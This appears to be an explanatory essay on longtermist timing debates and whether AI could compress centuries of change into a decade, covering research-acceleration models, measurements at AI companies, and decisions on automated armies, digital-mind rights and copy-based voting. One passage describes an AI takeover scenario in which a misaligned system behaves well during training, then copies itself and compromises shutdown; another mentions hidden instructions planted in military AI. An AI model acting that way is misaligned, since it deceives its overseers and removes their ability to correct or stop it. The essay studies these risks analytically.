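# Compressed history after transformative AI: whether early and later decisive moments merge into one period

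## Hinges of history and the choice between acting now and saving

Longtermism is the view that an action should be judged mainly by its effects over thousands or even billions of years. Longtermists tend to think that a few periods matter far more than the rest because the choices made in them are hard to undo. The arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may be one of those periods. More could follow, because someone will have to decide how to govern a world full of capable AI systems, what rights digital minds should have, and who may settle other star systems.

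If AI speeds up research and industry enough, such decisions could come within a few years, or even months, of each other and of the AI that triggers them, even though they seem centuries away. That possibility bears on an older, practical dispute among longtermists about whether to use money and effort now or build them up until they will do more good.

### What makes a time influential

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", though he asserted this more than he argued for it. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, gave the phrase a usable definition in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Suppose you can give one extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at either of two times, who must spend it on direct work, such as AI safety research, rather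 than invest it. The more influential time is the one you would choose. Investment includes both saving money and recruiting more longtermists.

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) gives a later and more careful version that makes the test quantitative. It defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a unit of resources does when someone spends it directly at that time. Longtermists judge that good by its effect on the long-run future. A hinge is a time of unusually high influentialness.

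Influence in this sense depends partly on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who had the chance to redirect all of human history, without any way of knowing it, would have lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but not an influential one. Giving them extra resources would have achieved nothing in expectation. A person can also be influential without using their influence. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they kept quiet.

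The expectations are those of whoever is deciding today where to send the resources. Suppose you think you have a 60% chance of making the right decision with them, which would be worth 1 unit of value, and that some later person has an 80% chance. Then it makes sense to pass the resources on, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 units of value. Resources can therefore be worth more at a later time because people will understand more by then, even if the opportunities are somewhat worse.

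### What waiting is worth

Compound interest makes the question practical. In the example from Riley Harris's *Summary* of MacAskill's paper, $1 that earns 5% a year after inflation grows to about $17,000 at today's prices in 200 years. If the return exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, the saver's share of that economy also rises sevenfold. Two centuries is also a very small part of a future that might last billions of years. Other things being equal, then, spending now is better only if a dollar does more than 17,000 times as much good today as a dollar spent in 200 years.

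That figure depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, though. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) works out when a philanthropist should spend and when to invest. In its basic model, as MacAskill describes it, the good from spending an amount *x* at time *t* is *h(t)* × *u(x)*, where *h* is influentialness, a scale factor for the opportunities of the time, and *u* rises more and more slowly as *x* grows. If *u* were the square root, a sum 17,000 times as large would do only about 130 times as much good. This matters mainly for funders big enough to use up the best opportunities.

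The money may also never be used as planned. Heirs can lose it or change their minds, and humanity can die out first. A 1% chance each year of such a failure cuts the expected 17,000 to about 2,300, and a 5% chance wipes out the gain. Much of the disagreement among longtermists is about how large that yearly risk is and how soon it peaks.

### Urgent and patient longtermism

Urgent longtermism is the view that resources do most for the long-run future if people use them now. MacAskill describes two views of history that would support it. In the first, which he calls the Time of Perils, humanity has had the power to destroy itself since it built nuclear weapons but does not yet have the wisdom to handle that power. In the second, some technology will soon let the people or machines that control it entrench their values indefinitely, and AI is the leading candidate. Both would favor spending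 now, because savings would be useless after extinction and of little use once nobody could displace those in control.

Patient longtermism is the view that resources do more if people save them for a more influential time. *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020), from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists its implications: research into which problems will matter most, a movement that grows steadily and lasts, savings for future longtermists to spend, and skills that will pay off later. Patient longtermists can accept that today's threats are serious, but they doubt that these are more pressing than later ones.

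In practice the two camps overlap a lot. As 80,000 Hours notes, even people who take patience seriously would spend something now, usually on AI safety and other risks to human survival. Working directly on problems is also one way to build a movement, so a patient longtermist may want plenty of it. Most people also give some credence to each view, so they disagree about how much to spend now and how much to save.

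### Is this the most influential time?

MacAskill's paper tests the strong claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He thought this quite unlikely, partly because of a base-rate argument. If humanity settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, and each settlement had a billion people per century for a billion years, there would be about a trillion trillion people to come. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, we should treat our own place among them as random, which makes the chance of being in the most influential million one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is still one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical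 significance provides a factor of around 3. The case that we live at a hinge of history rests on informal arguments about the future, and MacAskill thought it more likely that those arguments were mistaken somewhere than that the claim was true.

MacAskill added an inductive argument that does not depend on one's starting odds. Influentialness has risen through history as knowledge has grown. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, regarded slavery as natural, and could have done nothing about an asteroid. That person would have done better to save their money for people today to use. If knowledge keeps growing, people today should expect their successors to see them in much the same way. MacAskill concedes that the comparison is less clear-cut for 1920 or 1970.

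The philosopher Andreas Mogensen was not persuaded by either argument. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), he objects that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive to fill the galaxy, whereas Parfit called this period decisive because humanity might not survive it. If *N* is the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come, the right prior for being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* across the possible values of *N*, written E(1/*N*). This can be far larger than one divided by the average, 1/E(*N*), because small values of *N* contribute most to it. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure.

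Mogensen objects to the inductive argument because nobody has drawn a clear line between direct spending and investment. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, yet seems to count a lasting change in a society's values as direct work. If investment just means using resources now for some distant benefit, then everything a longtermist does is investment, and there is no choice to make between the two. The historical trend also gives no reason to save if direct work and investment have become more effective at the same rate over the centuries.

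Mogensen's point about the prior is correct as probability theory, and it greatly weakens the argument from the one-in-a-million-trillion figure. It doesn't establish that now is a hinge, because 1 in 77,000 is still a low probability. But someone deciding when to spend only needs to compare the present with the times their money could reach. MacAskill also considered this comparison, with a cut-off of 1,000 years. He granted that the present is unusual, with humanity on a single planet and its economy growing at a rate it cannot sustain for 10,000 years. But these features seemed to him to distinguish the next few centuries as a whole, not today in particular. He wrote that whether the most influential time is one century away or ten hardly matters for the decision to save. That decision depends much more on whether the most influential time falls within the lifetimes of people now living.

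MacAskill has since changed his view on this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing people who reason from broad historical trends with people who reason from mechanisms, and the second group had done better on the spread of coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also thought the next decade would be unusual because spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. The comparison is weak evidence because he kept no formal score. The argument from spending is stronger because the rise in AI's share of the economy is measurable and cannot continue for long.

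### Early and later hinges

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has long funded work on AI risk, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition concerns effects on society, so a system could meet it without excelling at every task. Superintelligence is defined by ability, as AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

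Lock-in is a state in which a choice, a set of values or a distribution of power becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a regime staffed by AI could lock in its power by storing a copy of a perfectly loyal system and repeatedly replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Dictators today, by contrast, depend on soldiers and officials who may desert. People can also choose lock-in, as when two countries build a treaty into their automated forces and cannot later back out. Either way, resources that arrive after lock-in can change much less.

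The early hinge is the development of transformative AI, including whether humans keep control of it. AI takeover is the standard example. An AI system whose goals conflict with its developers' might behave well throughout training, and by the time anyone noticed the conflict, it could have copied itself widely and compromised the means of shutting it down. People therefore have to prevent a takeover before or during development.

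A later hinge is a decisive choice that arises only after transformative AI exists. For example, a law dividing up other star systems would have almost no practical effect with today's rockets, but if AI-run industry made settlement feasible, the law could determine who controls most of the resources within humanity's reach.

Coming later does not make a hinge less important. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from the institute where MacAskill now works, gives a way to compare earlier and later hinges. The value of reducing takeover risk is the size of the reduction multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The value of improving that future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, and the future would then be half as good as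 it could be. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point gains half a point of value, while making the future without a takeover one point better gains 0.8 points. Which work deserves the money depends on how much each improvement costs.

Patient longtermists have usually pictured a long gap between the present and the most influential time. In 2020 MacAskill thought humanity might well stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, which would put the division of the stars far in the future and leave ample time for savings to grow and moral knowledge to mature. In 2025 he and Moorhouse thought AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The scenarios in Forethought's note have AI research fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045, a much shorter horizon than the 200 years in the compound-interest example.

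If that is right, the gap between the early and later decisive moments might close, leaving savings little time to grow. At 5% a year, $1 becomes only about $1.28 in five years. Returns could be far higher during an AI boom, which is part of the case for waiting in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* accepts that returns could be very high but argues that philanthropic funding will grow faster still. Patient longtermists also save in the hope that wiser successors will spend the money, and five years is not long for such people to appear, unless AI supplies the wisdom. Someone who saves today for the time when people divide up space may find that it comes in the same few years as the struggle to keep control of AI, with the same people in charge of both.

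## How AI could fit a century of change into a decade

The early and later hinges could come this close together only if AI made research and industry run many times faster than they do now. Compression means that changes that would once have taken decades or centuries happen in far less calendar time. The fast period is the months or years after transformative AI in which this happens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, makes the most detailed case for expecting such a period, arguing that a century of progress could happen in under a decade.

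The argument has three stages. In an intelligence explosion, AI capability rises very rapidly, at least partly because AI systems do AI research. The huge supply of artificial researchers then causes a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of discovery and invention. Finally, in an industrial explosion, better technology, especially robots, lets industry build more of itself without waiting for human workers. An earlier stage can proceed while a later one stalls, so each causal link needs its own evidence.

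### From computing power to artificial researchers

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with growth in "AI research effort", the number of human researchers it would take to match what all running AI systems contribute to research. Each year, the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold, and the cost of running a model of any given ability falls about tenfold. In late 2022, the model GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04. Together, the growth in computing power and the fall in cost would let companies run about 25 times as many equally capable AI researchers each year.

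MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort grows more than 500 times faster than human effort. This sounds more dramatic than it is because it is a ratio of annual percentage increases. 25-fold annual growth is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% increase in human effort. Doubling times are easier to picture. Human research effort doubles in about 18 years, and AI effort at this rate doubles in under three months.

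The gap matters little while AI contributes a small share of research. Once AI effort matches human effort, a point they call parity, total research effort grows at roughly the same rate as AI effort. In 2025 they thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. They sketched two versions of the decade after parity.

| Growth over the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
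|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train the best models | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 10 million-fold (5× a year) | 100 trillion-fold (25× a year) |
| Human researchers | About 1.5-fold | About 1.5-fold |

In the conservative version, electricity shortages have already stopped training runs from getting bigger, and efficiency is improving more slowly. The aggressive version adds a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved software does better research, which leads to further improvements without any new chips.

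Nobody knows whether such a loop would keep itself going. Suppose the first artificial researchers find ways to double the performance of their successors, but the successors manage only a 1.5-fold improvement on themselves. Progress then comes in a burst and fades. For it to accelerate, each doubling of research effort has to make the software more than twice as good, over many rounds. Past gains in several areas of software suggest returns that high, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of an accelerating loop at about even. I would not lean hard on

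 that figure, because the past gains came while computing power for experiments was growing along with the number of programmers, and extra labour alone may achieve less. There is at least room to improve: by some measures language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human does by adulthood. The conservative case also does without the loop entirely, so a century of progress in a decade doesn't depend on it.

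### How much research a century takes

More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. To allow for this, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* borrows an "idea production function" from the economics of growth:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate of technology, *A* is the level of technology (measured by productivity), *S* is total research effort, and *α* is a scaling constant. Each exponent represents a different kind of diminishing returns.

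Economists call the first kind "stepping on toes" because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so 100 times the effort in a given year yields only about 30 times the progress. The second kind is called "fishing out" because researchers find the easy ideas first. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level cuts the progress from a given amount of effort by about four-fifths. Both values follow *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers had risen about 20-fold since 1930 while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate.

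The pace of progress stays steady only if effort grows fast enough to make up for the ideas already found. Then *g* equals λ times the growth rate of effort, divided by β. If effort grows at 4% a year, *g* is 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which the paper treats as the normal pace. A century at that pace raises productivity about 3.5-fold.

To fit the century into a decade, technology has to advance at 12.5% a year. Effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, to reach that speed. It must then grow by 40% a year to maintain it, because researchers use up the easy ideas ten times as quickly. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 29). If effort climbs smoothly instead of jumping at the start, the paper's numerical answer is that it must roughly double every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade.

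In the conservative scenario, effort grows ten million-fold. By the same equation, productivity rises about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of normal progress. Effort 10,000 times larger than the century required produces only about three centuries of progress because most of it goes into ideas that have become very hard to find. Solving the equation in continuous time gives slightly lower results, about 280 years for the conservative case and 80 years for one doubling a year, but the margin remains wide.

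A bigger worry is that the equation's parameters come from a period in which research effort rose about 20-fold, while the conservative case applies them to a rise of ten million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried a more pessimistic equation, suggested by Trammell, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. With ten million times the effort, technology then advances about 13 times faster than normal, before any allowance for fishing out. They concede that on this version the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear.

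### Experiments, equipment and trials

Research also requires experiments, which the equation so far leaves out. In a drug trial, researchers have to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. Particle physicists need colliders, and a new chemical process needs a pilot plant. If the capacity to run experiments grows more slowly than AI effort, each additional artificial researcher achieves less.

In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking and physical inputs, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in the United States. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking rises from 21.5-fold to about 80-fold, and the growth needed afterwards rises from 40% to 57% a year. Over ten years that comes to roughly 7,000-fold. The paper allows for 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what the conservative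 scenario supplies. (One sentence in the paper gives the conservative figure as ten billion, but its table and its calculations use ten million.)

This version assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Economists who study bottlenecks doubt that. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential tasks that are hard to improve. Farming, for example, became so productive that it shrank to less than 1% of American output, while work that improved more slowly took up more of the economy.

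The results change greatly if the weights stay the same but thinking and equipment replace each other only half as easily (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1). Effective research effort is then 1 / (0.7/*C* + 0.3/*P*), where *C* is thinking and *P* is equipment, each equal to 1 at the start. If *P* stays fixed, effort cannot exceed 3.3 times its starting level however large *C* becomes, so research can run at most about 2.5 times as fast. Running it ten times as fast would take at least 6.5 times as much equipment. Nobody has measured how well thinking replaces equipment when thinking is nearly free, and the case for compression depends more on that number than on the exact values of λ and β.

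MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies to the objection that physical experiments would limit progress. A century of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply it even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Artificial researchers could also learn far more from each experiment by spending the equivalent of millions of years on its design and analysis, reanalysing old data, and replacing some experiments with simulations. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. By their estimate, determining these structures in the laboratory would have taken millions of researcher-years. And if equipment limited research, investors would have a strong incentive to build more of it, and people could run the experiments under AI direction until robots could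 take over.

The point about better experiments seems to me the strongest

 of these, since it amounts to making each piece of equipment count for more. The averaging argument helps less with the question of merging hinges. A century's worth of new theorems would not bring another star system within reach, whereas progress in software alone might be enough to create digital minds. If physical bottlenecks bind, some of the later decisions could come early and others much later.

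### From better technology to self-expanding industry

Machines have so far needed people to work alongside them. A factory owner who doubles the machines but not the staff gets much less than double the output, which is why industry has never grown explosively. If AI and dexterous robots could do almost all the work, that limit would disappear. Factories could make the parts for more factories, along with the power plants and chips to run them.

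MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple investment calculation to estimate how quickly this could happen. In their example, a robot costs $100,000 and does a job that pays a person $50,000 a year. The robot works nearly around the clock, about five times as many hours as a person, so it earns its owner $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year in running costs, such as electricity and repairs, it pays for itself in under six months. Robots would probably also get cheaper. Solar panel prices fell by about 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, and if robot prices followed the same curve, they would fall by 97.5% after a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production.

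Construction is slower. New power plants and high-tech factories take around one to three years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in ten months. If automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them were used for that, the number of factories would double about every 2.5 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, to show that physics allows much faster self-replication. But this is little evidence of whether engineers could build such machines within a decade.

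Industrial growth would also ease the equipment bottleneck. A stock of equipment that doubles every 2.5 years grows by about 32% a year. If research received its share of that equipment, the production function implies that technology would eventually advance about eight times faster than normal, even if additional thinking contributed nothing. So if thinking is a poor substitute for equipment, compression would be later and slower, at a pace set by construction, provided that the industrial explosion happens.

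Industrial growth driven by robots would start gradually, because people would have to build the first capable robots. Permits and local opposition could slow it further. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a single country willing to waive such rules would soon have most of the world's industry. This assumes that the country could get the minerals, machine tools and chips it needed, which its rivals might well refuse to supply.

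### The case for gradual change

The best-known argument against this view comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity or the internet and argue that it may change society profoundly, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, getting people to adopt them, and reorganising work around them. Faster invention does not automatically speed up the later stages, which depend on how quickly people and institutions change.

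Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electric power. Factory owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones wherever mistakes are dangerous, because developers there have to learn from real use and can expand only as fast as safety allows. They also doubt that we can learn much about an AI system's value to a law firm or hospital from a high score on a test of legal or medical knowledge.

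This account is persuasive for most of the economy, but less so for the intelligence explosion, in which AI companies are the first users of the tools they build. They can use their own AI systems for research without waiting for outside customers to reorganise. New firms could also be fully automated from the start, much as new factories could be designed around electric motors. Neither point would do much to speed up hospitals, courts or building permits, where the delay comes from procedures that people have deliberately made slow.

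*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on the automation of AI research, describes the same division among people who watch the AI companies. Some see AI's growing role in research as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see little more than better software tools. By late 2026, there were measurements relevant to this disagreement.

### Measurements from inside the AI companies

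METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their central finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

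METR's estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

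Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the analysis behind this conclusion is among the redacted material. Mowshowitz also notes that the result surprised well-informed people such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

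In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling implies a much larger effect on individual researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from growth in training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace means finding algorithmic improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when researchers work faster, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

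Such self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. Kwa (2026), at METR, made a separate estimate based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. All of Kwa's models implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

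If Cotra is roughly right that ten times the labour yields twice the progress, diminishing returns are already visible and are steeper than MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. If all research responded this weakly, a tenfold acceleration would need an initial jump of about 2,000-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and a total increase over ten years of about 60,000-fold instead of 620-fold. The comparison is crude, but even 60,000 is far below the ten million of the conservative case. Steeper diminishing returns like these would not rule out a century of progress in a decade, but a hard ceiling set by equipment could. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that AI companies are heading towards such a ceiling, because faster programmers still have to wait for computing time, electricity and verification.

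OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in the same month, tracks how the company's researchers use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the rise since March could understate the agents' improvement if researchers had begun to delegate harder work, or overstate it if they had learned which tasks the agents tend to fail.

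Sceptics can cite the same numbers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) measures tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and compares the length of those that agents complete inside the companies with the length that benchmark trends predict. At a success rate of 80%, the predicted tasks were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and the gap was widening. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that tests overstate what AI systems can do. It also shows that an agent can save its users a lot of time while still being far from able to run a research project, and METR's doubling requires only the time savings.

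### How far a speed-up in one field carries

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most in fields where researchers can make progress through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect much smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive.

Mathematics is the easiest test of the argument that AI could fit a century of change into a decade. A mathematician needs no laboratory, an AI system can try thousands of approaches at once, and a computer can check a finished proof, so the equipment term in the production function hardly matters. A rapid run of new proofs would show what abundant thinking can do, but not how well it can replace equipment.

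In a laboratory science, the same supply of thinking could produce a backlog of untested hypotheses unless experiments also became faster or more plentiful. Industry is more like a laboratory science than like mathematics, because it depends on physical work such as mining copper and pouring concrete. Speeding it up would first require advances in robotics and construction. Politics is even less like mathematics. No computer can check whether a constitution is acceptable to the people who will live under it, and when two states want the same resources, more analysis may sharpen their disagreement. AI can produce proposals and arguments much faster than before, but faster mathematical proofs would not be a reason to expect faster political agreement.

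### When the fast period might begin

Some forecasts made after METR's assessment put the start very close. Better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones, and Cotra reasons that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year.

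Records from a single company are weak evidence for either projection, and both assume that no new bottleneck appears. Naam points out that in influential forecasts, AI systems complete tasks by 2027 that would take a person years, far beyond what agents do in daily use at OpenAI and Google. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse gave a range in which parity is likely within two decades, which is wide enough to fit either view.

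These forecasts are all about when AI will reach a certain level, not how fast the world would change afterwards. Someone who doesn't expect parity until 2040 could still expect a century of progress in the following decade. The wait until 2040 would give savings time to roughly double at 5% a year, but it would not put more time between the decisions once the fast period had begun.

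## Three decisions that could arrive together: constitutions, digital rights and space

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between immediate extinction and the best outcome. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists many, including new weapons and highly persuasive machines. Three are questions that people might otherwise expect to argue over for generations: who commands automated armies and governments, what rights digital minds have, and who may take the resources of space. A different technical change forces each decision, so they could come in almost any order.

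### Who commands automated armies and governments

A constitution settles who may give orders and who may refuse them. Constitutions have never had to spell all of this out, because human soldiers and officials can refuse an order. That check disappears if AI and robots can do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants. Somebody then has to decide explicitly whose orders the machines obey and which orders they refuse.

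MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an American AI system instructed to obey both the Constitution and the president. How sure must it be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses? A system that refuses at 50% confidence would constrain a president far more than one that refuses only at 99%. Human officers face the same conflict, but they decide individually and don't all reach the same answer. Copies of a single model probably would, so the people who write its instructions would in effect be drafting constitutional law.

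Command could also change hands without any change in the law. Insiders might plant hidden instructions in the software of an automated army. A foreign enemy might take control of the army by cyberattack, whereas a missile strike could only destroy it. And if robots can build robots, a company at the technological frontier might produce its own army.

This decision could come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to be able to seize power with AI's help before AI could seize it alone, because an AI system that helps willing humans starts with whatever power those humans already have. Intermediate AI systems might be enough to help people do this. Automating a ministry takes only software, although a robot army couldn't be built until there were factories to produce it.

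The larger constitutional question is whether the world as a whole gets a government, with or without a written founding document. The major powers might agree to one to control new weapons or stop a dangerous race. Or one country might outgrow the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the second possibility with a toy equation in which the size of an economy at time *t* is e^(t²). If two countries follow this curve and one is a unit of time ahead, the ratio between their economies is e^(2t+1), which is 2.7 at the start, 20 at *t* = 1 and almost 150 at *t* = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant. The equation gives no date, since the unit could be a year or a decade, and nobody knows whether real growth would take this form. But if growth accelerates in roughly this way, a modest lead could turn into world domination without a war.

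A world government would be unusually hard to replace. National constitutions tend to end in war or revolution, or when a neighbour's success discredits them. A world government would have no neighbours to defeat or discredit it, and loyal automated forces would make revolution close to hopeless.

### How long founding documents have taken

People have sometimes written constitutions and treaties quickly, but even that pace would be slow in a period of rapid technological change. If technology advances ten times faster than normal, every month of negotiation brings ten months' worth of new technology for the negotiators to consider.

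| Document | Work began | Took effect | Time taken | Technological change meanwhile, at ten times the normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution of the United States | May 1787 | June 1788 | 13 months | 11 years' worth |
| Charter of the United Nations | August 1944 | October 1945 | 14 months | 12 years' worth |
| Outer Space Treaty | June 1966 | October 1967 | 16 months | 13 years' worth |
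| Constitution of India | December 1946 | January 1950 | 37 months | 31 years' worth |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | December 1973 | November 1994 | 21 years | 210 years' worth |

The treaties that were agreed quickly had advantages that might be missing in a period of rapid change. Allies who were winning a war wrote the UN Charter. The Outer Space Treaty built on principles that the UN had adopted in 1963, and nobody at the time could mine or settle anything in space. The Law of the Sea took so long partly because the United States and other industrial countries rejected its rules for mining the deep seabed, and a dispute about asteroids could easily cause a similar delay.

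AI could reduce the time needed to draft a constitution to hours, but drafting is often the shorter part of adopting one. The delegates in Philadelphia finished the US Constitution in under four months, and the ninth state ratified it nine months later. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace of change by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, about 30 newly independent states write their constitutions within a year, and the UN, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear in under eight months.

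### Rights for digital minds

A digital mind is an AI system, or a simulation of a person, with its own experiences or interests. Nobody knows what would make software conscious, so companies may create huge numbers of digital minds, or of systems that only resemble them, without being able to tell which they have made.

Lawmakers could pass welfare rules that limit what people may do to these minds and which ones people may create. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a sentient system should be able to express its interests accurately and to refuse a task for good reason, and that the law might ban simulating a living person without consent. Lawmakers could also grant economic rights, which would let digital minds own property, earn wages, make contracts and sue, and political rights, which could extend to voting.

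Digital rights become a pressing question as soon as enough people suspect that some software is conscious, even without advances in robotics or spaceflight. Commercial incentives will confuse the evidence by rewarding whatever behaviour sells. Companies that sell AI companions gain from systems that seem to have feelings, while those that sell AI labour gain from systems that deny having feelings or say they like to serve.

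Either choice could become hard to reverse. Digital minds with votes could vote against losing them. If lawmakers grant no protection, industries may come to depend on unprotected digital labour and fight any reform, much as industrial farming does now. Some harms would be easier to repair than the equivalent harms to humans, because a company that deletes a mind can restore it from a saved copy, though this would not undo any suffering.

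### The copying problem

Unlike a person, software can copy itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if each running copy of an AI had a vote ("one AI instance, one vote"), most political power would go to whichever minds copied themselves fastest.

In a country with 100 million human voters, a digital mind that doubled its numbers 20 times would have about a million copies and 1% of the vote, enough to decide a close election. After that, computing power would be the main limit. If the copies multiplied 25-fold a year, the recent growth rate for AI systems of a given ability, they would make up half the electorate in about 17 months. At the conservative estimate of fivefold growth a year, they would take just under three years.

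The copies wouldn't even have to keep running. At the 2025 price of $0.04 per million tokens, a copy that used 1,000 tokens to read a ballot and choose would cost 0.004 cents, and a million votes would cost $40. Any system that a country would seriously consider enfranchising would surely cost more, but even at 10,000 times the price, a million votes would cost $400,000, a small sum in national politics.

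The obvious fixes have their own problems. If all copies of one original shared a single vote, a million copies would have a millionth of a vote each, even if they had spent ten years in different jobs and come to disagree about politics. If copies instead earned separate votes once they differed enough, their makers would build in differences to gain votes. A country could fix digital minds' share of the total vote at 10%, which would protect humans but not other digital minds. A million copies of one mind voting alongside 100,000 independent ones would control 91% of that share. Licensing each new voter would work better, but it would let whoever issued the licences choose the electorate.

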